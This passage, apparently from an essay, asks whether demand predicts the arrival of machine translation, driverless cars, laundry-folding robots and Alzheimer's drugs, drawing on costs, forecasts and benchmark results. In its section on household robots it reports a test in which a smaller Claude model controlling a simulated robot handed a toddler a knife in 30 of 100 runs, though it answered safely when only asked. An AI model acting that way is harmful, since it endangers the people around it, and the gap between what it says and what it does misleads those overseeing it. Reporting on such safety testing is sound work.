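The first term is how likely *t* is as a sentence in its own language, which the computer estimates from ordinary text. The second is how likely *s* is as a counterpart of *t*, which it estimates from pairs of translated sentences. Given enough examples, such a system can learn that "pen" near "toy" usually means a playpen. It still has trouble with the inkstand sentence because it relies on word counts and has no information about the sizes of objects.

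Translation buyers paid for only part of the work behind statistical machine translation. The mathematics came from speech recognition. The text came from the Canadian parliament, whose translators had produced millions of sentences in English and French so that the country could govern itself in both languages. Faster computers came from an industry that sold them for other purposes, and ALPAC had already noted that translation research played "a distinctly minor role" in hardware advances. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded some of IBM's work, and after 2001 it paid for large programmes on Arabic and Chinese. So the security agencies that had wanted machine translation in the 1950s helped to improve the statistical approach, but mostly after IBM had shown that it was promising. In 2006 Google launched a free statistical translation service, which it funded with advertising revenue.

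Experts in 1960 did not expect progress to come from statistical methods. Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) included a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics", and ALPAC expected progress to come from a deeper scientific understanding of language. Given the computers and machine-readable text of the time, they had good reason to doubt that statistics would be enough.

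Neural networks came next. In 2014, Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at Google trained a network to read a whole sentence, turn it into a list of numbers and produce a translation from those numbers one word at a time. The same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention, which lets the network give more weight to the relevant source words as it produces each word of the translation. Google began moving its public service to neural networks in 2016, and reported that they made about 60 percent fewer errors than its statistical system on simple, isolated sentences. The networks ran on graphics processors that manufacturers had developed for video games, and used training methods that had recently succeeded with images and speech.

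At this stage, translation research also contributed to AI more widely. Researchers invented the attention mechanism for translation, and in 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on translation. This is the best evidence for demand pull in this case, since Google ran a translation service with a huge number of users and had good reason to improve it. But those users paid nothing, and the work built on a decade of neural network research that had other aims.

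Translation then became a by-product of large language models. Developers train these models to predict text in many languages, and investors fund them for their general usefulness, of which translation is a small part. In learning to predict text, the models also learn a great deal about the world, such as the typical size of a playpen. Bar-Hillel was right that good translation needed something like an encyclopedia, but he did not foresee that a machine could build one from ordinary writing.

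Dostert's forecast period ended in 1959, 18 years before the weather system, 47 years before Google's free service, and 57 years before its neural version. Someone who followed only the translation industry's research budget would have seen little sign that the last two were coming. A long-stalled capability is therefore more likely to arrive than its own field's efforts suggest, but the date then depends on work that the buyers neither fund nor direct.

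### Quality in 2025 and 2026

For ordinary text in major languages, machine translation is now good enough that researchers have trouble measuring its faults. The field's main annual contest covered 30 language pairs in 2025. Its results paper, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

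*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects hard cases. More than 300 contributors wrote 3,456 examples in 109 languages, each with a correct translation and rules for what any translation must get right. They could submit an example only if at most two of about ten leading systems passed it. On 911 of the hardest text examples, the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed roughly 40 percent, and Google Translate passed fewer than 4 percent. These figures are a poor guide to everyday quality because the contributors chose the examples to be hard for the systems. Newer models have also come out since.

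Word meaning is still among the most common difficulties. In one English sentence, two new nurses share the 100m men's world record. The leading systems translated "nurses" with a Czech word for female nurses, although the record implies that they are men. When the researchers showed models the rules in advance, the average pass rate rose from 7 to 90 percent. The models could usually translate correctly once they were told about the problem, but they had not noticed it themselves.

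Results are worse for languages with little written text, because every method since the 1980s has learned from text. When asked to translate "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a Tanzanian language, into Arabic, one model refused and another produced a question about a rabbit. Google Translate rendered a Hausa sentence about torrential rain as "This monsoon is marked", and another system described the rain as falling "in patches". Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists separate projects for Chakma, Ainu and the Amazonian language Nheengatu in the 2026 conference programme. Few people will pay much for translation into these languages, so weak demand and the technical barrier reinforce each other.

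Medical instructions, contracts and court documents are different because one wrong word can matter more than the quality of the rest. A reader in 1964 could see that "maritime piglets" was a mistake, but modern errors are usually fluent, and even people who know both languages overlook them. Zouhar and colleagues asked bilingual raters to score a sample of the hard cases out of 100. Human translations averaged 81 and Gemini's 77. After the raters saw the rules, the scores were 91 and 68. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator check machine translations of critical texts. For this kind of work, buyers still have to pay for a translator, as the Air Force did in 1964.

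## Driverless cars

Weak demand explains part of the history of machine translation, but very little of the history of driverless cars. A taxi firm without drivers would save one of its largest costs, commuters would get back the hours they spend driving, and around 40,000 people die on American roads each year. McKinsey's *Autonomous driving's future* forecast that autonomous driving in passenger cars would generate $300 billion to $400 billion in revenue by 2035, including revenue from systems that only assist a human driver.

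People have worked on driverless cars for a century. The Week's *Tech leaders promised we'd be riding in driverless vehicles by now* describes a remote-controlled car that drove down Broadway in 1925 and hit another vehicle. In the 1950s the Radio Corporation of America built a prototype road with wires that could steer cars, but officials balked at a cost of up to $200,000 per lane-mile. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a car that could cross about 140 miles of desert by itself, and no entrant got past eight miles. Five finished a similar course the next year. In 2009 Google started the project that later became Waymo.

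### What the $100 billion includes

A widely repeated estimate puts spending on driverless cars at $100 billion. The Week attributes this sum to "auto and tech giants" between 2010 and 2021. It probably comes from McKinsey's *Mobility’s future*, which added up investment in more than 2,000 transport companies since 2010. McKinsey counted $206 billion for autonomous vehicles and "smart mobility" together. Ride-hailing companies received $83 billion of that, a little over 80 percent of the smart mobility share, so the amount left for autonomous vehicles, in billions of dollars, is about

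206 − 83 / 0.8 ≈ 102

But McKinsey's autonomous category included chip companies ($51 billion) and makers of driver-assistance parts ($36 billion). If the $100 billion does come from this calculation, only about $15 billion went to everything else, including companies writing software to replace the driver. Venture capital and private equity firms supplied most of the money in McKinsey's data, and carmakers only 7 percent. But the total excludes what carmakers spent in their own laboratories. They put more than $200 billion into new technologies from 2014, about a fifth of it into something other than electric cars. The $100 billion is therefore a rough figure for a wider field, and nobody has published a reliable total for driverless cars alone.

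The figures for individual companies also need careful interpretation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) reports that Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion. That figure matches what the two companies pledged, which included a Volkswagen subsidiary they valued at $1.6 billion, so it was not all cash. Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM), was losing $5 million a day by the end of 2022, or about $1.8 billion a year. Press reports put GM's total spending on Cruise at more than $10 billion, and Apple's spending on its car project at a similar amount. Apple's total includes designing an electric car as well as the software to drive it.

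As companies spent more, they raised their estimates of what success would cost. Industry respondents in McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* expected a company to need more than $5 billion before it could launch a robotaxi (a taxi with no driver), about twice the estimate in the previous survey, from 2021.

### Promises and results

| Year of promise | Company | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
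| 2015 | Google | The project's head wanted his 11-year-old son not to need a driving licence in four and a half years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2016 | Ford | A mass-produced car with no steering wheel, for taxi services, in 2021 | Ford closed Argo in 2022 |
| 2016 | Lyft | Driverless cars giving most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its driverless division in 2021 |
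| 2017 | GM | A large driverless taxi service in 2019 | Cruise had about 32 cars in San Francisco in 2022, and GM shut it down in 2024 |
| 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by 2022, for perhaps a million trips a day | About 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 |
| 2019 | Tesla | A million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020, and about 30 in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each |

Waymo is now the most successful of these companies in the United States, and it missed its target by a wide margin too.

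*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty forecasts that executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of them had come true, even late.

### Brooks's own predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published his own predictions with dates, and he has scored them every year since. Many people thought he was a pessimist at the time. He now thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall, but his record on driverless cars is much better than the executives'.

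Most of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than" some year, so they count as correct if the event never happens. For instance, he predicted that no American freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. He was right, but nobody was planning one, and he later marked the prediction as too optimistic.

The main dispute is over Brooks's prediction that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. By the end of 2024, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that he admits "looks and feels like this". He does not count it because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door.

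In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user calvinfo, one commenter called this "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. A disengagement occurs when the car or a person switches off the automated driving during a test. Brooks objects instead to the advice that remote staff give while the car keeps driving itself. Companies do not publish how often this happens, and he says people believe it is every few miles.

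The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, classes Waymo's cars as Level 4, which means that they do all the driving without human supervision under certain conditions. Brooks thinks that Level 4 rules out remote help. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) now accepts remote help for another prediction, that fifty large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, and still expects to be right. If he also accepted it for the 2032 prediction, his only remaining defence would be that the pick-up points are inconvenient. He seems to have been right about how slowly the technology would spread, but about eight years too pessimistic about when a usable service would start.

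### Why safety takes so many miles to prove

Crashes by human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year, but deaths are rare relative to the distance driven. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles they drove, or one every 92 million miles. A typical American driver would need about 7,000 years to drive that far.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. If deaths happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To be 95 percent confident that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, we need a distance so long that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it without a death:

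*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. If one person died, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require around 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before its maker released it to the public.

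These calculations assume that we know nothing about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objected that anyone building a driverless car would take many precautions, which give some confidence in its safety before the first mile. The researcher still accepted that strong claims "remain hard to prove". Companies also change their software all the time, and an old version's miles are weaker evidence about a new one.

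Rare situations make a driverless car hard to build, as well as hard to prove safe. Suppose a car handles ordinary driving perfectly but cannot handle 1,000 kinds of unusual situation. Each comes up once in 100 million miles and leads to a death one time in a hundred. The car then causes 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. Its developer drives 10 million test miles with a safety driver on board, meets about 95 of the 1,000 situations and fixes them all. The death rate falls only from 10 to about 9. If the developer drove ten times as many test miles, it would find and fix about 630 of the situations, and the car would still be more than three times as deadly as a human driver.

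This explains how a company can have an impressive demonstration and still be many years from a product. Almost all miles are ordinary driving, so a car that has mastered it looks nearly finished, much as a machine translation did when only four words in a sentence were still unsettled.

Waymo's recent problems are of this kind. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks describes another case, in which an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back, and he stood in front of the car to stop it. A human driver would have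 seen that the truck would be there for a while and turned round.

### Waymo in late 2026

*Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. That is about 7 percent of the million trips a day that the company talked about for 2022. Its 4,488 cars average about 16 rides a day each. The service covers 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

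The safety record on these rides is good. Waymo's own analysis covers 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its main result, reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), is 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000.

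An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. It used crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

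Two limits of the IIHS study probably make Waymo look safer than it is, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explained. Waymo's cars made no driverless trips on freeways during the study period, and they often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. Neither analysis can establish whether Waymo has a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo's 271 million miles almost equal the minimum that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that minimum applies only if nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. The Waymo was not to blame, but death rates for human drivers also include crashes like this. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a useful comparison.

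Waymo's driverless cars have had trouble on freeways. The company stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones, and in June it recalled more than 3,800 cars for that fault, according to Dent's *Waymo Recalls Over 3,800 Robotaxis That Might Drive Onto Closed Freeways* (2026). After the rides resumed, three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped freeway rides everywhere the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

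At the end of the month Waymo issued two recalls of its whole fleet. One was for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, which Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, which happened eleven times between 1 October and 9 November, with nobody hurt. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company's only fix for this so far is to keep the cars off freeways. Although a regulator imposed the ban, the cause was technical, since the cars could not reliably recognise a closed road.

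### How the inference from demand did

Demand for driverless cars clearly led to a large effort to build them. Even the narrowest count of spending comes to many billions of dollars, and several of the world's richest companies took part.

Whether demand brought driverless cars depends on what counts as arrival. Google demonstrated the capability in 2015, when a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars. A working product has existed since 2020, but only in some places. Wide use at an acceptable cost has not arrived. All of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 come to less than 0.01% of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. Many people in 2016 expected a car that a family could buy and send anywhere, and no such car exists.

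The cost is also uncertain. Waymo had $5.6 billion of new funding to spend on expansion in 2025, and at the end of that year its revenue was running at about $350 million a year. Besides its remote staff, it pays people around $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business ever makes a profit.

Demand was a poor guide to when driverless cars would arrive, but people who took the missed deadlines as proof that the technology was decades away also forecast badly. The Potomac Institute's *Autonomous Vehicles* cites a 2019 article in which experts put self-driving vehicles with passengers at least ten years away. Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public the next year. The Los Angeles Times wrote in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) that sceptics had felt vindicated when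 the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets of San Francisco. That order applied to Cruise, and Waymo kept driving. Industry insiders are still shifting their forecasts to later dates. The trade publication Movemnt reports that the 91 decision-makers in McKinsey's 2025 survey expected adoption to take longer than earlier respondents had.

### Why similar money gave different results

Waymo began with an easier version of the problem. The Information reported that Waymo chose the suburbs of Phoenix to launch first, while Cruise's cars were swerving and hesitating in city traffic and sometimes braking for roadside bushes. Phoenix has wide streets and little rain. Waymo also mapped each area in detail before offering rides there, and fitted its cars with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It then added cities a few at a time.

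Tesla tried to solve a much harder problem with less equipment. It wanted to make customers' existing cars drive themselves on any road, mainly using cameras. Tesla could charge $15,000 for software called Full Self-Driving that still needed an attentive driver, so it earned money from the demand for driverless cars without meeting it.

Argo lost its owners' support in 2022, when Ford decided that keeping 2,000 people working on driverless cars was no longer the best use of its money, although a driverless taxi would have been worth as much as before. Apple reportedly changed its mind several times about how much of the driving its car should do, and cancelled the project in 2024 without having shown a car to the public. By then, Alphabet had supported Waymo for fifteen years.

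Cruise was closer to success than either. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then ran over her and dragged her about twenty feet. California suspended the company's permit, partly because Cruise had not been open about the dragging, and GM gave up on robotaxis a year later. Cruise failed because of its conduct as well as its technology.

These explanations are easy to make fit after the event, and there are only a handful of companies to compare. Even close observers could not tell in advance which would succeed. In January 2023, after three rides in Cruise's cars, Brooks called its service "much more impressive and real than any other company's attempts at deployment", but Cruise stopped operating before the end of that year.

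## Robots that handle laundry and clothing

Investors funded driverless cars long before the cars worked. They put far less money into household robots until recently, although people have wanted them for decades. A Wall Street analyst quoted in *Time* in 1983 expected personal robots to start selling in earnest in about ten years. In 2005 a South Korean minister predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects these and many similar forecasts, which have so far proved too optimistic.

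### What the work is worth

According to the US government's time-use survey, Americans aged 15 and over spend an average of about ten minutes a day on laundry. There are roughly 275 million of them, so the total is

275 million × 10/60 × 365 ≈ 17 billion hours a year

At $15 an hour, that time is worth about $250 billion a year. People would pay much less to avoid the chore, since many fold clothes while watching television. But even if they paid a tenth of that amount, people in one country would spend $25 billion a year on this chore.

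Clothing factories have the same problem with cloth. A sewing machine does the stitching, but a person still has to pick up the pieces, line them up and guide them under the needle. The International Labour Organization estimated that about 65 million people in Asia worked in textiles, clothing and footwear in 2019. If they earned $200 a month on average, their wages would have come to about $156 billion a year.

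That total is misleading because each worker earns so little. A machine that replaced one sewing worker on Bangladesh's minimum wage would save roughly $1,300 a year. To pay for itself in five years, a $100,000 machine would have to do the work of about fifteen people, before counting electricity and repairs. Total demand is therefore enormous only for a machine that is very cheap or very fast.

### Why cloth is hard for machines

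A shirt is harder to describe to a robot than a mug because it has no fixed shape. A mug's position and orientation take six numbers, while even a crude description of a shirt, a grid of 30 by 30 points with three coordinates each, takes 2,700. Most of those points are hidden when the shirt lies in a heap, and it is hard to tell a sleeve from a fold in the body in a camera image. *ALOE* (2026), a paper on training robots to fold T-shirts, lists failures such as closing the gripper on nothing, picking up several layers at once, and starting to fold before the shirt is flat.

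Zhuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *FoldBack* that a missed grasp spoils every later fold, because the robot carries on as if the cloth had moved.

Engineers often train robots in simulation, where practice is inexpensive, but this works less well for cloth. Whether a fold holds or slips depends on the friction between layers, the stiffness of the fabric and exactly where the gripper pinches it. A simulator has to approximate these, and a small error can make a grasp that succeeds in simulation miss on the real cloth.

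The alternative is to record real movements, but few recordings exist. Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), which would take over 700 million hours to read at 250 words a minute. Nobody had a reason to record the forces and joint angles involved in folding shirts, so robotics companies have to pay people to make these recordings, usually by steering a robot's arms by remote control. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) used 545 such demonstrations, totaling 5.7 hours, for a set of tasks that included folding clothes. The trained robots sometimes repeated a folding step they had already finished.

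### Folding machines from 2010 to 2021

In 2010, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed robot to fold towels it had never seen. The robot lifted a towel from a pile and turned it in front of its cameras until the software found the corners. It folded all 50 test towels successfully, but took an average of almost 25 minutes for each. By 2022, another Berkeley system, SpeedFolding, could fold a crumpled garment in about two minutes, with a success rate of 93 percent.

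Two companies tried to sell folding machines before the technology was ready. The Japanese company Seven Dreamers announced Laundroid, a wardrobe-sized robot, in 2015 and raised about $60 million in 2016 from investors including Panasonic. It planned to charge around $16,000. Laundroid needed five to ten minutes per garment, so a load of thirty would have taken two and a half to five hours. Seven Dreamers went bankrupt in 2019.

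FoldiMate aimed for a much cheaper machine, at just under $1,000, by having the owner clip each garment to the front. The machine then pulled the garment in and folded it. This design avoided the hardest part, finding a sleeve in a heap, but left the owner with much of the work. The company closed in 2021 without bringing the machine to market.

For decades, hotels and hospitals have had machines that quickly fold sheets and towels. Staff usually feed the machines by hand, and the items are flat rectangles of a few known sizes. As with the Canadian weather forecasts, engineers met the demand by solving a narrower problem.

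### Sewing

Governments wanted automated sewing too. Japan's trade ministry ran a project on it for most of the 1980s. In 2012 DARPA gave a little over $1 million to SoftWear Automation, an Atlanta company, partly because American law requires the armed forces to buy uniforms made in the United States. SoftWear's machines keep the fabric flat on a table and track it with cameras. In 2017 a Chinese manufacturer announced it would install 21 of the company's production lines in Arkansas, each making a T-shirt every 22 seconds at a labour cost of 33 cents. Nine years later, people at sewing machines still make nearly all of the world's T-shirts.

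In 2016, the inventor Jonathan Zornow stiffened fabric with a plastic that dissolves in water, so that an ordinary industrial robot could handle it like sheet metal, and then washed the plastic out of the finished T-shirt. It was a good demonstration, but the method added two steps to making a very cheap product.

### Robots that learn from examples

Since 2024, most of the progress in folding has come from vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, trained one called π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. In October 2024 the company showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer, carrying them to a table and folding them.

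*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that folds laundry without any extra training for that task. It was as successful as a version the company had trained specially for laundry, and folded more items per hour. The researchers also tried it on a pair of longer, heavier arms, though its training included no examples of those arms folding laundry. It folded a T-shirt about as well as skilled human operators did when they first steered those arms by remote control.

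These were the company's own tests. The research paper *χ0* (2026) classifies flattening and folding one T-shirt within three minutes as an easy task.

### Cloth handling in 2026

Several experiments from the autumn of 2026 tested separate parts of handling laundry. *LaGarNet* (2026) trained a system in simulation to flatten crumpled clothes, then ran it on real clothes without further training. In *RotateIt! Fast and Reliable Single-Arm Garment Unfolding via Online-Adaptive Dynamic Rotation* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a single arm lifted a garment and spun it so that the layers swung apart. FoldBack starts with a garment that is already flat. It checks each grasp by comparing the cloth below the gripper before and after lifting. If the grasp failed, the robot reverses its movement and tries again at least four centimetres away.

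Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November. Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, and *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) gives results for some of them. The earlier model failed every time at both clothing tasks in the table.

| Test | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
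| *LaGarNet* | Flatten a dress or skirt | 10 out of 10 |
| *LaGarNet* | Flatten a long-sleeved shirt | 4 out of 10 |
| *LaGarNet* | Flatten trousers | 3 out of 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unfold a garment new to the robot | 75.6% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Fold a flat garment | 75.2% (best earlier method: 45.7%) |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Hang up a cardigan | 62% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Fold trousers | 40% |

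This is fast progress, but a household robot has to do every step in sequence. If one robot unfolded clothes as well as Zhang's and folded them as well as Zhuang's, and the failures were independent, it would succeed with 0.756 × 0.752 ≈ 57 percent of garments. The owner would have to refold about nine in a basket of twenty.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 did much better in car factories. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot, picked parts out of bins on working Mercedes-Benz lines in Hungary and Germany and put them into trays in the order the line needed, and it succeeded 96 percent of the time. The parts were metal brackets, though, which keep their shape. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that this was a proof of concept and the companies did not disclose the number of trials or the speed of the line. At that success rate, the robot makes one mistake in every 25 parts, which may be too many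 for a production line.

### Outside the laboratory

Robots do far worse when somebody else chooses the task and the room. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems in September and October at 124 sites, including homes, offices and food courts. Evaluators made up tasks using whatever was at hand, then made 5,699 comparisons in which they ran two systems on the same task without knowing which was which. No system succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any category of task, including cloth and other soft objects. The systems succeeded 31 percent of the time on tasks that evaluators rated as easy (1 to 4 out of 10) and 0.4 percent of the time on the hardest tasks.

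Training on a single task helped greatly. When the researchers gave five of the systems 100 demonstrations of putting a towel in a basket, recorded with the same robot in the same place, their success rates ranged from 36 to 100 percent. A company can therefore make an impressive video of almost any single chore, but the video shows little about how the robot would do on other chores or in other houses. Even with this much training, none of the systems that controlled the study's humanoid robot completed any of its five tasks, one of which was loading clothes into a washing machine.

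General-purpose language models failed at the same chore in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave them control of a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at a task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then made ten attempts in new rooms. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It made no mistakes playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a moving cart. But no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The simulated cloth may explain some of that failure, but the real humanoid did no better.

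### What people can buy

The Straits Times' *Humanoids have bodies. They still need brains* (2026) reported that humanoid robots boxed, made lattes and did "a whole lot of laundry" at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Products are much scarcer than demonstrations, and the early ones rely on human help. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, and offered to have an employee steer it remotely through chores it could not do. In early 2026 another start-up, Weave Robotics, offered customers around San Francisco a stationary laundry-folding robot for about $8,000, with staff who correct its mistakes over the internet.

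A household robot also has to be safe around children. Bhamidipaty and her colleagues had Anthropic's Claude models control a simulated robot, and one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so that rate is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. But the same models nearly always behaved well when they only had to say what they would do.

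Laundry robots have reached the first two of the three levels of arrival. They have folded laundry in demonstrations since 2010, and a limited product has only just appeared, but they are not yet widely used at an acceptable cost.

### Where the recent gains came from

Much of the improvement came from AI research that had nothing to do with housework. π0.7 started from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images. A separate image generator, BAGEL, gives it pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Google DeepMind used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated copies of real scenes, generate thousands of practice exercises and work out from videos why a robot had failed.

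Language models not built for robotics can now compete with models designed to control robots. In 901 of the RoboColosseum comparisons, a general model and a specialised one attempted the same task. The general model got further in 394, the specialised model did in 265, and the rest were ties. In Huh, Gu and colleagues' *HomeBody* (2026), GPT Astra directed a humanoid robot that tidied an unfamiliar kitchen without any new robot training. It relied on a library of existing skills from robotics research, such as picking things up and opening drawers.

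The timing of investment also suggests that money followed technical progress. Housework was no more of a burden in 2024 than in 2015, when Laundroid appeared. Yet Physical Intelligence raised $400 million in 2024 and another $600 million a year later, many times what Seven Dreamers had raised. The most obvious change was the success of large language models, which gave investors reason to think the same approach might work for robots.

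Demand for robots still matters because it funds the collection of training data. When Ai and colleagues trained a model without recordings of earlier models' attempts, it did worse at every task they compared, including laundry. Only the robotics industry has a reason to produce such recordings. Simulations of the kind that Gemini 4 Argon generates may reduce the need for them, but Gemini Robotics 2.5 had the benefit of those simulations and still failed at folding trousers more often than it succeeded.

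## Drugs for Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia, the loss of memory and reasoning that eventually leaves people unable to look after themselves. Alltucker (2026) reports that 7.4 million Americans aged 65 and over have it, or about one in nine. The Alzheimer's Association's *About Alzheimer's* puts the cost of dementia to the United States at $409 billion in 2026, and values the unpaid care that relatives and friends gave in 2025 at another $446 billion. Patients, insurers and governments would pay for a drug that stopped the disease.

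Companies and governments have committed a lot of money to finding an effective drug for Alzheimer's. *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for “ex vivo clinical trials”* cites an estimate that testing Alzheimer's drugs in people cost $42.5 billion between 1995 and 2021. The US National Institutes of Health raised its yearly spending on dementia research from about $450 million in 2011 to nearly $4 billion by 2025. In 2012 the US government adopted a national plan to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's by 2025.

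Those sums are still small compared with the demand. Twenty-six years of drug testing cost about as much as dementia now costs the United States in five and a half weeks. In *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014) counted 108 trials of Alzheimer's therapies then under way and 1,438 of cancer drugs, although Alzheimer's cost the American economy more than cancer did. They thought companies preferred to develop cancer drugs partly because about 19 percent of them succeeded.

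### How often the drugs failed

The same study produced the field's best-known statistic, a failure rate of 99.6 percent. Cummings and his colleagues searched the US government's register of clinical trials for 2002 to 2012 and found 413 trials of 244 compounds. They set aside 14 compounds still in phase 3, the final large trials before approval. Regulators had approved only memantine among the other 230, a success rate of about 0.4 percent.

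This method counts a compound as a failure if it had not won approval, even if it was still in an early trial. The result also depends heavily on the dates. Memantine won approval in 2003, so a count starting in 2004 would have included no successes, while one starting in 1993 would have included four older drugs too. All five drugs ease symptoms without slowing the disease. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* (Guth, 2026) applies the 99.6 percent figure to drugs meant to change the course of the disease, but about four in ten of the trials counted tested treatments for symptoms.

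Two later counts left out drugs still in development and gave success rates several times higher. One is in *Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2022 review of failed trials, and NeurologyLive reported the other.

| Count | Period | Approved | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and colleagues | 2002–2012 | 1 | 229 | 0.4% |
| 2022 review (phases 2 and 3 only) | 2004–2021 | 2 | 98 | 2.0% |
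| NeurologyLive | Since 1995 | 6 | 117 | 4.9% |

The 2022 review compares its 2.0 percent success rate with an average of 17.8 percent for all diseases. Its two successes were weak. Biogen has since withdrawn the first, aducanumab, and China approved the second, a seaweed extract, conditionally and based on a single trial. Replacing them with lecanemab and donanemab, which US regulators approved in 2023 and 2024, keeps the number of successes at two. Counting aducanumab as a failure and adding six prominent failures since 2021 brings the failures to at least 105, so the success rate is still no more than about 2 percent.

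### Why the disease is hard to treat

In Alzheimer's disease, clumps (plaques) of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid build up outside nerve cells, and tangles of another protein, tau, form inside them. Researchers disagree about which of these changes does the damage. Many patients also have more than one disease. The Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* describes an autopsy study of 447 older people whose doctors had believed they had Alzheimer's dementia. Only 3 percent had the brain changes of Alzheimer's alone, 82 percent had those changes plus signs of at least one other dementia, and 15 percent had a different dementia instead. Even a perfect Alzheimer's drug might have done little for many of them.

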